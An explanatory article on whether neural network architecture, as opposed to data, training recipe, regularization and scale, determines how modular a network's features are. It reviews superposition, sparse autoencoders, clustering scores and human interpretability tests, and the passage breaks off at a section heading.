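# Does architecture determine how modular a neural network's features are? Separating it from data, objective, regularization and scale

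## What is feature modularity, and why is the effect of architecture hard to isolate?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Training adjusts the weights until the network does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. As it trains, the network comes to represent properties of its inputs, called features, such as a curved edge, a dog's snout, or the fact that a sentence is in French. Feature modularity is the degree to which these features, and the computations that use them, are separate from one another in the network, so that someone can study or change one independently of the rest.

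Feature modularity seems to vary between networks of different design. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, clearly match a feature such as a curve, while such neurons seem rare in large language models. This difference might come from the architecture, meaning the form of a network that is fixed before training (its layers, connections, activation functions and normalization). But the two kinds of model also learn from different data and by different recipes, meaning the other training choices (the objective, optimizer, regularization, data augmentation and number of steps), and any of these might produce the difference.

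### What each architecture fixes in advance

In a fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the layer before. It multiplies each input by a separate weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The design fixes very little beyond the number of layers and their width. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained such networks to read handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels and the first hidden layer has 64 neurons, so that layer alone needs 784 × 64 = 50,176 weights. The design contains no information about which pixels are adjacent, so the network could learn the task just as well if the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way.

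A convolutional network's wiring builds in two assumptions about images, called locality and weight sharing. Locality means that each neuron receives input only from a small patch of the layer below. Weight sharing means that the same small set of weights, a filter, slides across the whole image, so a filter that detects a curve in one corner detects it everywhere. The outputs of one filter form a channel. According to the survey *Vision Transformers in Precision Agriculture* (2025), these constraints greatly reduce the number of weights and help the network generalize. The region of the image that can affect a neuron, its receptive field, widens with each layer but stays centred on the same spot, as *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) explains. The network can therefore combine information from distant parts of an image only after several layers.

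A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or square patches of an image, and keeps one vector of numbers for each. These vectors form the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its output to. In attention layers, each position draws information from other positions in proportions that depend on the content. Other layers are small MLPs that process each position separately. Attention has no built-in preference for neighbours. Image transformers keep a little locality because they cut the picture into patches. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* describes an experiment that removes even this by making every pixel its own token and learning positions from scratch.

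There is also no reason to expect each coordinate of the residual stream to carry one feature, which matters for any claim about single neurons. An activation function acts on each coordinate of a layer separately, and this makes the coordinates special; Elhage and colleagues call them a privileged basis. Convolutional channels and the neurons in a transformer's MLPs have one. For word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, they point out that one could apply any invertible matrix, undo it in the weights that follow, and have an identical model with completely different coordinates. They class the residual stream with the embeddings.

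### Units, features and superposition

A unit is one neuron, or one channel of a convolutional layer. A feature is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the third definition, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. For comparing networks, a feature can be defined more loosely as a property of the input that the network represents, whether with one unit or with a direction across many units. A direction is a fixed pattern of activity whose strength gives the feature's value.

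A unit that responds to a single feature is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. A leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by using overlapping directions. A space of *n* dimensions can hold at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. Because the directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. This interference is small if features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input.

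*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two independent features, each present with probability *p*, share a single number *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. A decoder interprets a positive *h* as *f*₁ being present and a negative *h* as *f*₂ being present. It fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability *p*². At *p* = 0.05, that is one input in 400. A network that stored *f*₁ perfectly and always predicted that *f*₂ was absent would be wrong about *f*₂ on one input in 20.

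Polysemantic units can also arise without superposition. If two features have one unit each and the representation is rotated by 45 degrees, both units respond to both features, but the feature directions remain perpendicular and reversing the rotation recovers the original representation. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) makes the same distinction but, for brevity, calls models with less superposition "more monosemantic", so papers that use the same term may not measure the same thing.

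To find features that do not line up with units, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of learned directions. There are usually many more directions than units in the layer, but most are zero on any given input. Ideally each direction is one feature, but in practice an SAE gives only a rough estimate of a network's features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million directions, the model's language-modelling loss rose to that of a model with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Shi, Li and colleagues collect cases in which an SAE splits one known feature into several, and others in which directions that barely moved from their random starting point score almost as well as trained ones.

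Ablation is the other basic tool. An experimenter replaces the activity of a unit, or of a subspace (the space spanned by a group of directions), with zero or another value such as its average, and then measures what the network can no longer do.

### Four things called modularity

With these terms it is possible to separate four properties that all go by the name of modularity.

A network is structurally modular if its units form groups that connect strongly within themselves and weakly with each other. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* by turning trained networks into graphs, with units as nodes and the sizes of the weights as the strengths of the links. They used an algorithm to divide each graph into 12 groups, then scored how well separated the groups were. This method uses only the weights and never runs the network on an input,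 so a clean division doesn't show what the groups do, or whether they do anything distinct.

Clustering of unit functions is a property of a network's activity. Lange and colleagues grouped units by two kinds of similarity: whether inputs drive the units in similar ways, and whether the units affect the output in similar ways. The two measures produced quite different groups within the same layer of the same network. Functional clusters are also only loosely tied to wiring. Lange and colleagues cite work by Béna and Goodman in which extremely sparse connections between modules did not always guarantee separate functions. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) accordingly gives one recurrent network (a network that feeds its activity back into itself over time) two modularity scores, one from the weights and one from correlated activity.

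Correlated activity is only indirect evidence of function. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, tested function more directly in small fully connected networks that performed five tasks at once. They silenced weights one at a time to see which task's output changed, then kept roughly the quarter of weights that had the most effect on one task and silenced all the rest. The remaining weights could still do much of that task but did worse on the others.

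The contrast between InceptionV1 and language models concerned monosemantic units, meaning units that each carry exactly one feature. This property depends on whether features line up with the units, so the 45-degree rotation destroys it without mixing any features together. Monosemantic units also need not form clusters, because the weights could densely connect all of them.

Of the four, separable subspaces put the fewest limits on where a function sits but require the strongest proof. That proof is a double dissociation, a standard from the study of brain damage: ablating part A impairs function A and spares B, and ablating part B does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for it in recurrent networks with the tanh activation function, trained on 11 cognitive tasks. For two unrelated tasks, ablating groups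 of units gave a dissociation score of 0.00, which indicates no modularity. Ablating subspaces showed a good deal of it, with a score of 0.37 for subspaces found by rotation and 0.47 when any well-behaved invertible linear map was allowed.

That evidence is for recurrent networks. For vision and language models, Saha and colleagues used retrieval tests. For instance, they checked whether an image's nearest neighbours in a "content" subspace showed the same scene, and whether its neighbours in a "style" subspace shared its artistic style. Their abstract also describes these results as dissociation under ablation, but retrieval is a weaker test because it shows only that the information is separable. The network's own performance might still collapse if either subspace were removed. They name a behavioural test of this as a natural next step.

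### Why it matters for editing

Much of the practical interest in modularity comes from the wish to change one thing in a network without side effects. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, studied methods that correct facts in a language model by altering a weight matrix directly. These methods treat the matrix as a memory in which a key (the activation pattern for a subject) retrieves a value (what the model knows about it). After a series of edits, the value for some unrelated fact *j* has shifted by

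Δⱼ = Σᵢ p(kᵢ, kⱼ) · δᵢ

where δᵢ is the change that edit *i* needed to make and p(kᵢ, kⱼ) is the overlap between the edited key and the unrelated one. With zero overlap the unrelated fact stays exactly as it was. Otherwise the disturbances accumulate, and two well-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, ruin a model after dozens or hundreds of edits. Hu and colleagues found overlap in every layer of every language model they examined, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1, though less of it in larger models. Their conclusion that overlap is the fundamental reason for the failure depends on the memory picture being right, and other faults in the editing methods may contribute.

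The formula measures the overlap between keys after whitening, a linear transformation that evens out the variance of the activations. Two keys can share all their units and still have zero overlap after whitening. The property that protects unrelated facts is therefore closest to separable subspaces, and even in a network full of polysemantic units, it could in principle be possible to edit one fact without changing unrelated ones.

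Edits can also remove a shortcut that a model has learned. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, reviewed by Shi, Li and colleagues, a classifier built on the small language model Pythia-70M had learned to guess people's professions from their gender. A human annotator examined 67 SAE directions that drove its output and ablated the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, whereas ablating 55 random directions left it unchanged.

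### Two networks that differ in nearly everything

Suppose an image classifier with convolutional layers scores higher on modularity than a transformer language model. The table lists what usually differs between two such models besides architecture, though individual models vary.

| | Convolutional image classifier | Transformer language model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Grids of pixel values | Sequences of discrete tokens |
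| Objective | Choose one label from a fixed list | Predict the next token at every position |
| Dropout | Often used | Often absent |
| Weight decay | Common | Common, at a different strength |
| Augmentation | Random crops and flips | Usually none |
| Optimizer | Often stochastic gradient descent | Usually a variant of Adam |
| Size | Millions of weights | Hundreds of millions to many billions |
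| Length of training | Many passes over the same images | Often about one pass over a huge corpus |
| What the researcher measures | Channels | MLP neurons or the residual stream |

Dropout and weight decay are forms of regularization, which are constraints on training meant to help the network perform well on new data. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the units at each training step, so the network can't depend on any single unit. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, usually through a penalty on the sum of the squared weights.

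Several factors in the table, including data, are credible confounds, meaning that they differ along with the architecture and could themselves produce the observed difference. Elhage and colleagues gave a toy network two dimensions in which to store five features. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the same architecture kept all five, as overlapping directions arranged in a pentagon. If text contains more rare features than photographs do, language models might have more polysemantic units than vision models for that reason alone.

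Dropout is another plausible cause of modularity. In their small fully connected networks, Lange and colleagues found that it raised the modularity score more than the other kinds of regularization they tried, because groups of units became near-copies of each other. Those experiments cannot show whether the same happens in large convolutional networks or transformers.

An invented example shows what a single confound does to a comparison. Imagine that the two networks match in everything except architecture and dropout. The convolutional network had dropout and scores 0.60. The transformer had none and scores 0.40. Nobody has trained the other two combinations. Here is one way in which they might have turned out:

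| Invented scores, case 1 | With dropout | Without dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | **0.60** | 0.40 |
| Transformer | 0.60 | **0.40** |

The bold figures are the two measured scores. In this case dropout adds 0.20 to either network and architecture adds nothing, so the whole gap comes from dropout. The missing cells might equally have been these:

| Invented scores, case 2 | With dropout | Without dropout |
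|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | **0.60** | 0.60 |
| Transformer | 0.40 | **0.40** |

In case 2, dropout makes no difference to either network and the whole gap comes from architecture. The measured scores are the same in both cases, so we cannot use them to tell which case is true. Training more copies of the same two networks would give more precise estimates of the 0.60 and the 0.40, but it would not distinguish the cases. Training a convolutional network without dropout would help, since it should score about 0.40 in case 1 and about 0.60 in case 2. A score of 0.50 would mean that dropout accounts for half of the gap, at least in the convolutional network. Dropout might act differently in a transformer (an interaction), and checking that would require training a transformer with dropout.

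## Can one measure be applied fairly to different architectures?

Comparing 0.60 for a convolutional network with 0.40 for a transformer, as in the invented example, makes sense only if the same score means the same amount of modularity in both, and often it doesn't. One common measure gives different architectures different scores before training, and a published ranking of a convolutional network above a transformer rests partly on a loophole in the test.

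### The normalized cut

Filan and colleagues measure structural modularity by the normalized cut, or n-cut, of a graph. Let A_ij be the strength of the link between units *i* and *j*, or zero if there is no link. The degree of a unit is the sum of its link strengths, dᵢ = Σⱼ A_ij, and the volume of a group of units, vol(X), is the sum of their degrees. W(X, X̄) is the total strength of the links that lead out of group X. For a division of the network into *k* groups,

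n-cut(X₁, …, X_k) = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

Each term is the share of a group's link weight that leaves the group, so a low n-cut means a modular network. Without dividing by volume, the best score would usually come from separating one weakly connected unit from the rest. If we pick one of the *k* groups at random, then pick one of its link ends with probability proportional to the link's weight, the chance that the link leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by *k*.

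Take a network with two inputs (a₁, a₂), two hidden units (b₁, b₂) and two outputs (c₁, c₂), with these link strengths:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 4 | 1 |
| a₂ | 1 | 4 |
| c₁ | 4 | 1 |
| c₂ | 1 | 4 |

Each input and output has degree 5 and each hidden unit has degree 10. The group {a₁, b₁, c₁} has volume 5 + 10 + 5 = 20. Four links of strength 1 lead out of it, so it adds 4/20 to the n-cut. The other three units form a mirror-image group that adds the same amount, so the n-cut is 4/20 + 4/20 = 0.4. Separating the two inputs from everything else gives a much worse n-cut of 10/10 + 10/30 = 1.33.

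With six units one can try every division. With thousands that is hopeless, because finding the lowest n-cut is NP-hard. Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem and turns the answer back into groups:

1. Put the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D and compute the normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A).
2. Find its *k* eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor.)
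3. Give each unit *k* coordinates, namely its entries in those eigenvectors.
4. Group units with nearby coordinates, using the standard k-means algorithm.

For the six-unit network and two groups, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector has the same entry for every unit, so it can't tell them apart. The next eigenvalue is 0.4, and its eigenvector has the entry +1 for a₁, b₁ and c₁, and −1 for the rest. For a₁, the average of its neighbours' entries, weighted by link strength, is (4 × 1 + 1 × (−1))/5 = 0.6, and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which matches the eigenvalue. K-means then separates the +1 units from the −1 units, giving the same two groups found by eye.

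The method has weaknesses even within one architecture. Fully connected networks gave similar results with 4, 7 or 10 groups instead of the usual 12, but with two groups none of them was significantly clusterable. Some networks trained with weight decay had an n-cut near zero only because a few units had become disconnected from the rest, and Filan and colleagues retrained those networks.

A deeper difficulty is that different weights can compute the same function. If b₁ is a ReLU unit, multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the link strengths but not the network's output for any input. In the six-unit network, the best division then puts both inputs with b₁ and both outputs with b₂, at an n-cut of 0.41. The score is almost the same as before, but the groups are quite different. Filan and colleagues standardize the weights in experiments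 that train fully connected networks specifically to be clusterable, but the definition of n-cut does not include this step.

### Graphs for different architectures

Filan and colleagues represent a fully connected network as a graph whose nodes are the input pixels, hidden neurons and outputs, and whose link strengths are the absolute values of the weights. They ignore biases and neurons that have lost all their connections through pruning (the deletion of small weights).

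A convolutional network needs different choices, because it applies the same filter at every position in the image. Filan and colleagues treat each channel in the hidden convolutional layers as a node, and leave out the input and the fully connected layers at the end. They sum the absolute values of the weights between two channels, which form a small grid, for instance 3 × 3, rather than a single number. If the network uses batch normalization, which rescales each channel's activity during training, they also adjust the weights for that rescaling.

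These choices are sensible, but they make a node one neuron in the first graph and a whole map of positions in the second. Summing nine weights also reduces their relative variation. If the weights are independent, the relative spread of the sums is a third of that of single weights. A transformer would need further decisions about attention heads and about the residual stream, whose coordinates may not be meaningful.

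The scores of untrained networks show how much the starting point varies. Filan and colleagues measured the n-cut of three designs at initialization:

| Network before training | n-cut with 12 groups |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, 4 hidden layers of 256 neurons | about 10.2 to 10.4 |
| Small convolutional, 3 layers of 64 channels | 10.90 to 10.95 |
| VGG-16, a much deeper convolutional network | 8.45 to 8.63 |

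None of these networks has learned anything, yet on this scale the VGG is far more modular than the other two. A rough calculation suggests that depth explains much of the gap. Suppose that all links between neighbouring layers are equally strong and that each pair of neighbouring layers has the same total link weight. With three layers, no division into 12 groups can have an n-cut below 11. Twelve layers can be divided into six pairs of neighbouring layers, with each pair then split in half. A group in the middle has a quarter of its link weight inside it, a group at either end has a third, and the n-cut is about 8.7. The fully connected graph has six layers, counting inputs and outputs, and dividing it into three pairs, each split four ways, gives about 10.2. Real networks have uneven layers, so the close match with the measured values is partly luck. Still, a difference of two points between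 a deep and a shallow network does not show that they learned different things.

### Shuffled weights

Filan and colleagues call the raw value absolute clusterability and add a relative measure to address this. For each trained fully connected network, they make 50 copies and randomly rearrange the weights within each layer. For a convolutional network, they shuffle the link strengths between channels, which keeps the grids of weights intact. They then count how many copies have an n-cut as low as the trained network's, and calculate how many standard deviations the trained network's n-cut is from the copies' average.

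The test is needed because uneven weights produce groups by accident. If pruning removes 90% of the links, for example, the remaining graph will be denser in some regions than in others by chance. The shuffled copies have the same mixture of strong and weak weights as the trained network, so if the trained network scores as more modular, the difference must come from how its weights are arranged.

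The six-unit network shows the difference between the two values. Each of its layers contains two 4s and two 1s, which can be arranged in six ways, giving 36 arrangements for the network. Six of the 36, including the original, have the lowest n-cut, 0.4. The original looks neatly divided, but one shuffle in six matches its n-cut, so its score would not be significant by any ordinary test.

Comparing a network with shuffled copies of itself can reverse the impression given by its absolute score. Inception-V3, an image classifier that processes its input in several parallel branches, has a very low n-cut of 2.906, which Filan and colleagues attribute to that design. Its shuffled copies average 2.938, so nearly all of its apparent modularity comes from its architecture.

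Shuffling within layers preserves the number of layers, their widths and the pattern of connections, so a relative score removes the modularity that comes from these alone. This is appropriate for measuring what training added. But when the question is how much modularity is due to architecture, the relative score may leave out part of the effect being measured, so the raw score is needed too.

Relative scores can also rank networks differently depending on whether the gap between a network and its shuffles is measured in n-cut or in standard deviations. Filan and colleagues report an n-cut of 7.90 for ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, against an average of 8.51 for its shuffles, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The gap of 0.61 is about two standard deviations. For the 34-layer ResNet-34 the gap is 0.057, less than a tenth as large, but its shuffles vary so little (a standard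 deviation of 0.001) that the network lies dozens of standard deviations below them. ResNet-18 therefore ranks as more modular by the raw gap, but ResNet-34 does by the number of standard deviations. Both have a p-value of 0.01, the lowest that 100 shuffles can give, so p-values cannot rank them.

How the weights are shuffled affects the comparison too. In pruned fully connected networks, Filan and colleagues also tried shuffling only the weights that survived pruning, which preserves the pattern of missing links. These copies were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones, so the difference between them and the trained networks was smaller.

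### The modularity score Q

The other common score comes from network science. For a graph with total link weight L, divided into groups *s*,

Q = Σₛ [ lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)² ]

where lₛ is the link weight inside group *s* and dₛ is the sum of its units' degrees. The first term is the share of all link weight that falls inside the group. The second is the share one would expect if link ends joined up at random, with each unit keeping its degree. This expectation is called the null model. In the six-unit network L is 20, each group has 8 inside it and degrees that add up to 20, and Q = 2 × (8/20 − (20/40)²) = 0.3.

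Even a random graph can have a high Q. The null model makes a random division of any graph score about zero, but researchers report the highest Q over all possible divisions, and there are so many that one of them will score well by chance. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004) calculated how high that score is in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*. For example, if each pair of 200 nodes is linked with probability 0.02, a node has about four links, and the graph has roughly 400 in all. A random division into seven groups would have about 8 links inside each group, while the best division typically has about 36. Its Q is then 7 × 36/400 − 1/7, or about 0.49.

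They also give an approximate formula for the best score of a random graph with S nodes and link probability *p*:

Q ≈ (1 − 2/√S) × (2/pS)^(2/3)

For the same random graph, it gives a Q of 0.54. Doubling the number of links per node lowers Q to 0.34, though the graph is just as random. If one architecture produces sparser graphs than another, it will tend to score higher on Q for that reason alone. Guimerà and colleagues conclude that a network's modularity is meaningful only when compared with that of comparable random graphs.

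Lange and colleagues compute Q from the similarity between units rather than from their wiring. Every pair of units has some similarity, so the graph is dense and weighted, and the formula above doesn't apply. They use 500 untrained networks as their reference instead. They also doubt that the null model suits this purpose, because it was designed for links that either exist or don't. It isn't obvious that the similarity expected between two units by chance is the product of their average similarities.

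### Clusters by input and clusters by output

Q also needs a definition of similarity, and this choice can matter more than the formula. The two kinds of similarity that Lange and colleagues compared, by inputs and by effects on the output, each came in two forms. The "upstream" forms are:

- covariance, the extent to which two units rise and fall together across the test images;
- input sensitivity, the extent to which changing the same pixels changes both units.

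The "downstream" forms are:

- output sensitivity, the extent to which changes in the two units move the final layer in similar ways;
- the loss Hessian, which measures how far the effect of one unit on the training loss depends on the activity of the other.

They computed each with and without normalization, which made eight versions. The upstream versions mostly agreed with one another about which units belong together, as did the downstream versions, but the two families disagreed with each other. This disagreement was already present in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly.

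Two units might both respond to a loop at the top of a handwritten digit, one adding evidence for a 9 and the other subtracting evidence for a 4. A measure that groups units by their inputs would pair them, but one that groups units by their effects may not. So an architecture could have cleanly separated groups on one definition and blurred ones on the other. It is unknown whether the disagreement is as wide in large convolutional networks or transformers as in these small fully connected ones. Until someone checks, a comparison between architectures that uses one family of measures shouldn't be assumed to hold for the other.

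### A test on people with unequal baselines

Features are supposed to make sense to humans, so asking people directly might avoid these problems. Zimmermann and colleagues did this for nine vision models. Participants saw images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it least, then picked which of two new images also activates it strongly. Guessing should give 50%. Participants chose correctly 83% of the time for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 80% for ViT-B/32, an image transformer.

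*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) describes a loophole that lets participants choose the right image without knowing what the unit responds to. If the least activating images all show corn and one of the two new images does too, a participant can rule that one out and choose the other.

To find out how much this matters, they repeated the test for these two models but replaced the most activating images with images ranked 25,000th out of 50,000 by how strongly they activated the unit. Participants could learn almost nothing about the unit from these replacements. The least activating images stayed the same. If the test measured only understanding, accuracy should have fallen to 50%.

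Accuracy fell to a baseline of 60.0% for ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%; 2,480 trials, 62 participants) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (51.3% to 55.9%; 1,840 trials, 46 participants). The intervals don't overlap, so the baselines differ between the two models. Subtracting them reverses the ranking, because ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own (27 in Colin and colleagues' figures).

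Subtraction is one way to correct for guessing. Another is to assume that a participant understands a share *u* of the units and always gets those right, and succeeds on the others at the baseline rate *g*. Accuracy is then u + (1 − u)g, so u = (accuracy − g)/(1 − g).

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Published accuracy | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
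| Difference, in points | 23 | 26.4 |
| Estimated share of units understood | 57.5% | 56.9% |

With this correction, the two models tie. Which model is better depends on how participants combine elimination with understanding, which can't be determined from this experiment. But the published three-point lead is smaller than the difference in baselines, so it can't support a claim about the two architectures. It is also unclear why ResNet-50's least activating images revealed more about the answer.

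For their own comparison of six vision transformers, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with a pointing task. After studying a feature's examples, a participant clicks where it should appear in a new image. The score depends on the activation at the clicked spot, expressed as its percentile *p* among all the pixels of the image. If the image's average activation lies at percentile p_μ, then

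s = 0.5 × p/p_μ when p is below p_μ, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ) otherwise.

A click on a spot of average activation therefore scores 0.5 whether the feature covers half the image or only a small patch. This puts features on a common scale, but their chance scores still differ. Random clicks average 0.75 − 0.5 × p_μ, which is 0.5 for a diffuse feature with p_μ = 0.5 and 0.3 for a concentrated one with p_μ = 0.9. Real people also don't click at random, but tend to click on the main object. Repeating the control with uninformative examples in the pointing task would measure each model's baseline directly.

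### Do sparse autoencoders remove the problem?

Colin and colleagues tested SAE directions in their six transformers, so that a network whose features don't line up with its units would not be at a disadvantage. But an SAE is also a trained network, whose type, width, sparsity level and random seed can each affect the score.

SAEs trained with the same settings can fit some networks better than others. Colin and colleagues gave each SAE ten times as many directions as the layer has dimensions and allowed 38 to be active at once. The SAEs reconstructed between 71% and 90% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. When they retrained each SAE from a different seed, between 50% and 84% of the original directions reappeared. To check whether this drove their results, they restricted the analysis to directions that reappeared, which changed no model's score by more than 0.033 on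 a scale from 0 to 1. Reconstruction quality didn't explain how the models ranked either. These checks are reassuring about seeds and fit, but a different type of SAE might have found different features.

The type of SAE can greatly affect how many features it recovers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of directions and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations on every input, recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the number only on average over a batch of inputs, recovered 3 out of 3,200, yet still explained about 67% of the variance, which would normally be considered a decent fit.

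When some features were much rarer than others, as happens in language models, the TopK SAE recovered 43% of features and the other three types recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common features. So if two networks separate their features equally well but one has more rare features, the SAE will miss more of that network's features, and the difference could easily be mistaken for an effect of architecture.

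*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this with geometry. In an SAE that uses ReLU, each direction is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations. A single direction can therefore pick out a concept exactly only if a flat boundary can separate all of its examples from everything else. Isolating a concept surrounded by other concepts takes several directions together. In a TopK SAE, only a limited number of directions can be active at once, so whether one is active also depends on how strongly the others respond. If two architectures arrange the same concepts differently in activation space, different types of SAE may suit them.

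The scores are also in doubt, since nearly random directions can score almost as well as trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues kept parts of SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B at or near random values during training. The best of these SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for making targeted edits to what the model recalls, against 0.72.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomized versions of the same models. One version was the model at initialization. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either in every layer or in all layers except those that convert tokens to vectors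 and back.

To score the SAEs, a language model wrote an explanation of each direction from examples of text that activated it. It then received passages with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether those tokens activated the direction. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were close to chance in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared, so the method doesn't give high scores to everything.

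One explanation for the interpretable features of a random transformer is that their structure is already in the text. Most words are rare, so the vectors that enter the network behave like sparse features in superposition. Multiplying them by a random matrix changes the features' directions but not their sparsity. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that a random MLP makes its inputs look sparser. They did not establish which effect matters more in transformers.

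The trained models did differ from the random ones in the variety of tokens their SAE directions responded to. In a random model, most directions responded to one token or a few at every depth, while in a trained model, the directions in later layers responded to a wider variety, a sign of more abstract features. Heap and colleagues measured this variety by the entropy of each direction's activity over tokens, which is low if a single token accounts for most of the activity. They claim only that a high average interpretability score is not evidence that SAEs find something real in trained networks, not that SAEs find nothing real there.

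When architectures are compared, part of an SAE score may therefore come from the data and the untrained network, and that part can vary between models. Random models scored relatively low at the smallest sizes, and the gap to trained models narrowed as the models grew. If a transformer for text scores higher than a convolutional network for images, the first check should be how an untrained copy of each scores.

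### Checks before comparing architectures

A measure is ready for use across architectures when it passes these checks in each of them:

1. It detects structure that someone has put there on purpose. Filan and colleagues provide a way of planting it: before training, they assign every hidden neuron one of ten tags at random and weaken the links between neurons with different tags. Planting the same amount in each architecture and scoring the networks straight away would show whether equal structure gets equal scores. Their own results can't settle this, because they weakened the links more in fully connected networks than in convolutional ones and scored the networks after training.

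2. It has a known baseline. For structural scores this means untrained networks and shuffled weights, for SAE scores random networks, and for tests on people uninformative examples. If the baselines differ, a ranking should hold up under more than one reasonable way of correcting for them.

3. It doesn't change when someone rewrites the network without altering what it computes. Reordering the units or rescaling a ReLU unit should have no effect. Rotation is a special case, since it should leave a measure of separable subspaces alone but should change a measure of monosemantic units.

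4. It doesn't reward size. Within one architecture, researchers can vary the depth, the width and the number of groups to find out how far the score moves for those reasons alone.

5. The ranking survives other settings that are equally defensible, such as a second type of SAE, new seeds, or downstream similarity in place of upstream.

6. It predicts what ablation does. If one network scores higher than another, removing one of its groups should impair one function and spare the rest more cleanly than in the other network, and more cleanly than removing a random group of the same size.

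## What have comparisons between architectures found, and what did they leave uncontrolled?

Researchers have ranked architectures by how cleanly their features separate since at least 2017. Because training many large networks is expensive, they have mostly compared networks that others had already trained. Each of those networks came with its own training data and recipe, so the rankings reflect whole training runs, not architecture alone. A few comparisons controlled many more of these differences, and their results are less one-sided.

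### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues published an early and influential ranking in *Network Dissection* (2017). They collected 63,305 images in which people had marked where each of 1,197 concepts appears, including objects, materials and colours. For each channel of a convolutional network, they found the level that its activity exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions, and marked the regions above that level. They then compared these regions with the labelled regions for each concept:

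IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in at least one of them)

A channel counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio, called intersection over union, was above 0.04. The network's score was the number of concepts with at least one detector.

The threshold is lenient. Suppose a channel's regions cover 1 million pixels across all the images and the dogs cover 2 million. An overlap of about 115,000 pixels is enough to meet the 0.04 threshold, so nearly nine-tenths of the channel's strongest activity could fall on things other than dogs. A high score therefore means that many concepts have some matching unit, which is a weaker claim than that the units are monosemantic.

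ResNet ranked first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. All four are convolutional networks, and Bau and colleagues compared versions trained on the same images, either object photographs from ImageNet or scenes from a collection called Places. But the training methods differed. For example, AlexNet and VGG used dropout, while ResNet used batch normalization.

The networks also differed in width, and a count of distinct concepts can rise just because a layer has more units that could match one. The last convolutional layer has 256 channels in AlexNet, 512 in VGG-16, 1,024 in GoogLeNet and 2,048 in ResNet-152. Width can't explain the whole ranking, since VGG scored higher than GoogLeNet despite having half as many channels, but it may explain much of the gap between AlexNet and ResNet.

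Bau and colleagues also changed some of these factors one at a time in AlexNet. Widening its last convolutional layer produced detectors for more concepts. Without dropout it had fewer object detectors and more texture detectors, and with batch normalization it had fewer detectors overall. Training on Places instead of ImageNet raised the score, and training without labels lowered it. So several of the factors that differed between the ranked networks could change the score even when the basic design stayed the same. Batch normalization lowered AlexNet's score, yet the top-ranked ResNet uses it. Either something else about ResNet outweighs this effect, or batch normalization acts differently in the two designs.

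### Subnetworks found with masks

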